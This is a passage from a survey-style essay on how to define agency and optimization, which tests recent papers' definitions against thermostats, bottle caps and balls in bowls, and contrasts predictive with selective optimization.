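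Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but having more than one option does not make a choice arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined a frame mathematically, so there are no comparable rules for agency. They also suggest that people might choose frames by how well each one predicts or explains, in which case the choice would not be arbitrary.

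Their claim that one can treat any system as if it had a goal has some mathematical support. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only a system's inputs and outputs. It proves that a system's behaviour contains no randomness if and only if that behaviour is the single best policy for some goal in some environment. A thermostat with a fixed rule, a broken thermostat and a bottle cap all meet this condition, but a thermostat that switches at random does not. The paper says that this casts doubt on the idea behind *Agents and Devices*, that one can in principle tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable goal exists, not that it is simple. *Agents and Devices* could still exclude the cap if the only goals that fit the cap's behaviour were more complicated than its rule.

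Beliefs are almost as easy to attribute as goals. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a different version of this claim in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. A thermostat is a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, the thermostat and the room stay in the good set forever. An observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as its sensor readings come in.

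The definition does not require a regulator to correct anything, so a bottle cap qualifies. If the good set is every state in which the water is in the bottle, and nobody disturbs the bottle, the system stays in that set. One can attribute to the cap the belief that the water is in the bottle, and this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues allow for models this trivial, and they say that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The result extends McCarthy's three beliefs to a large class of systems, but it gives no way to exclude the cap.

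### The thermostat as a case to exclude

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 use the thermostat as an example of what their definitions of agency exclude, whereas McCarthy used it in the 1970s to show how little a system needs in order to have a belief.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a definition based on the one by Kenton and colleagues. It describes a thermostat's decisions as reactive and its model of the world as implicit in its design. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) treats the thermostat as agent-like only in a broad, metaphorical sense, and reserves agency for systems that use a model of the world to deliberate.

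*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores a thermostat on a list of features and gives it partial credit for feedback, because the thermostat senses the effect of its own switching. But the thermostat only compares the temperature with the set point and never assesses whether a difference matters, so the paper classifies it as a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), the thermostat shows that behaviour alone cannot establish agency, because a thermostat "merely reacts", while animals have inner processes that let them evaluate alternatives. Merely reacting is a doubtful reason to deny that a system is an agent. AlphaGo's network also reacts without looking ahead, yet the goal of winning at Go predicts its moves far better than any short list of rules.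 The paper's better argument is that a brain keeps its capacity for agency when something stops the body from moving, so an observer who sees no action may still be looking at an agent.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of creature-like patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, discusses Heylighen's view that goals are attractors far from equilibrium, which rules out the ball in a bowl as goal-directed. The paper suggests placing the ball, the simulated creatures and people on a single scale according to features of their attractors, such as how many dimensions they have and what happens near the edge of the basin, but leaves open whether this would work. The scale would replace a sharp line that Heylighen drew partly to fit intuition. But it would rank systems by complexity, which is not obviously the right measure, since Bedau's most elaborate pendulum might then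 rank above a thermostat.

### Selective and predictive optimization

An online post called *Optimisation* distinguishes two ways that something can come to be good at achieving an outcome. In predictive optimization, predictions about how to achieve the outcome guide the behaviour, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. In selective optimization, some process has kept the behaviour because it achieved the outcome, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. In AI, a program that searches ahead in Connect Four is predictive, and a network trained on Atari games by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce error) is selective. Many things are mixtures of the two, such as dogs, which people bred deliberately.

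The distinction matters most when circumstances change. A predictive optimizer can work out a new way to reach its goal, within the limits of its model of the world. Selection tends to produce things that do badly in unfamiliar conditions and need not intend the outcomes they reliably bring about. People evolved tastes that once helped them reproduce, and now use contraceptives and eat too much ice cream. This is close to Filan's worry about trained controllers. The distinction between prediction and selection differs from Demski's contrast between selection and control, which would count searching ahead as selection.

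Bottle caps fit the distinction badly. A footnote in the post counts behaviour as predictive if a predicting entity crafted it, which would include the cap and the thermostat. Yet a cap cannot adjust to a wider bottle, so it does not generalise as predictive optimizers are supposed to. Suppose one engineer designs a cap by calculation, and another makes a thousand random shapes and keeps the one that leaks least. If the two caps are identical, the first is predictive and the second selective, even though they will behave alike on every bottle. Knowing whether an object itself makes predictions helps more in predicting what it will do next than knowing how it was made. A ball in a natural valley is in neither class, since nothing predicted or selected its path.

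One reader of the post doubted that gradient descent is selection, because it has no population of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it effectively chooses among possible small steps by how much each would reduce the error. A third asked whether prediction is itself a kind of selection, in which a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. If so, the useful contrast may be between selection inside a system and selection of the system itself, which would bring the distinction close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer as something that searches internally.

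*What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* asks whether there is an accepted threshold for counting as an optimizer or whether that depends on the observer. The reply calls this an open research question and cites the posts by Filan and Flint. Its rough rule is that something is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target across different starting conditions and despite obstacles. By this rule, a language model that has only learned to continue text is not much of an optimizer, because a different prompt radically changes what it does, whereas AlphaGo always tries to win at Go.

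The rule ranks a thermostat above a ball, which any barrier can stop, but the language model example is less clear. A new prompt changes the model's result, but turning a thermostat's dial also changes its result, and nobody takes that as a sign that it wasn't regulating the temperature before. If the model kept returning to the task in its prompt when someone interfered, the prompt would be working like a dial setting rather than a starting condition.
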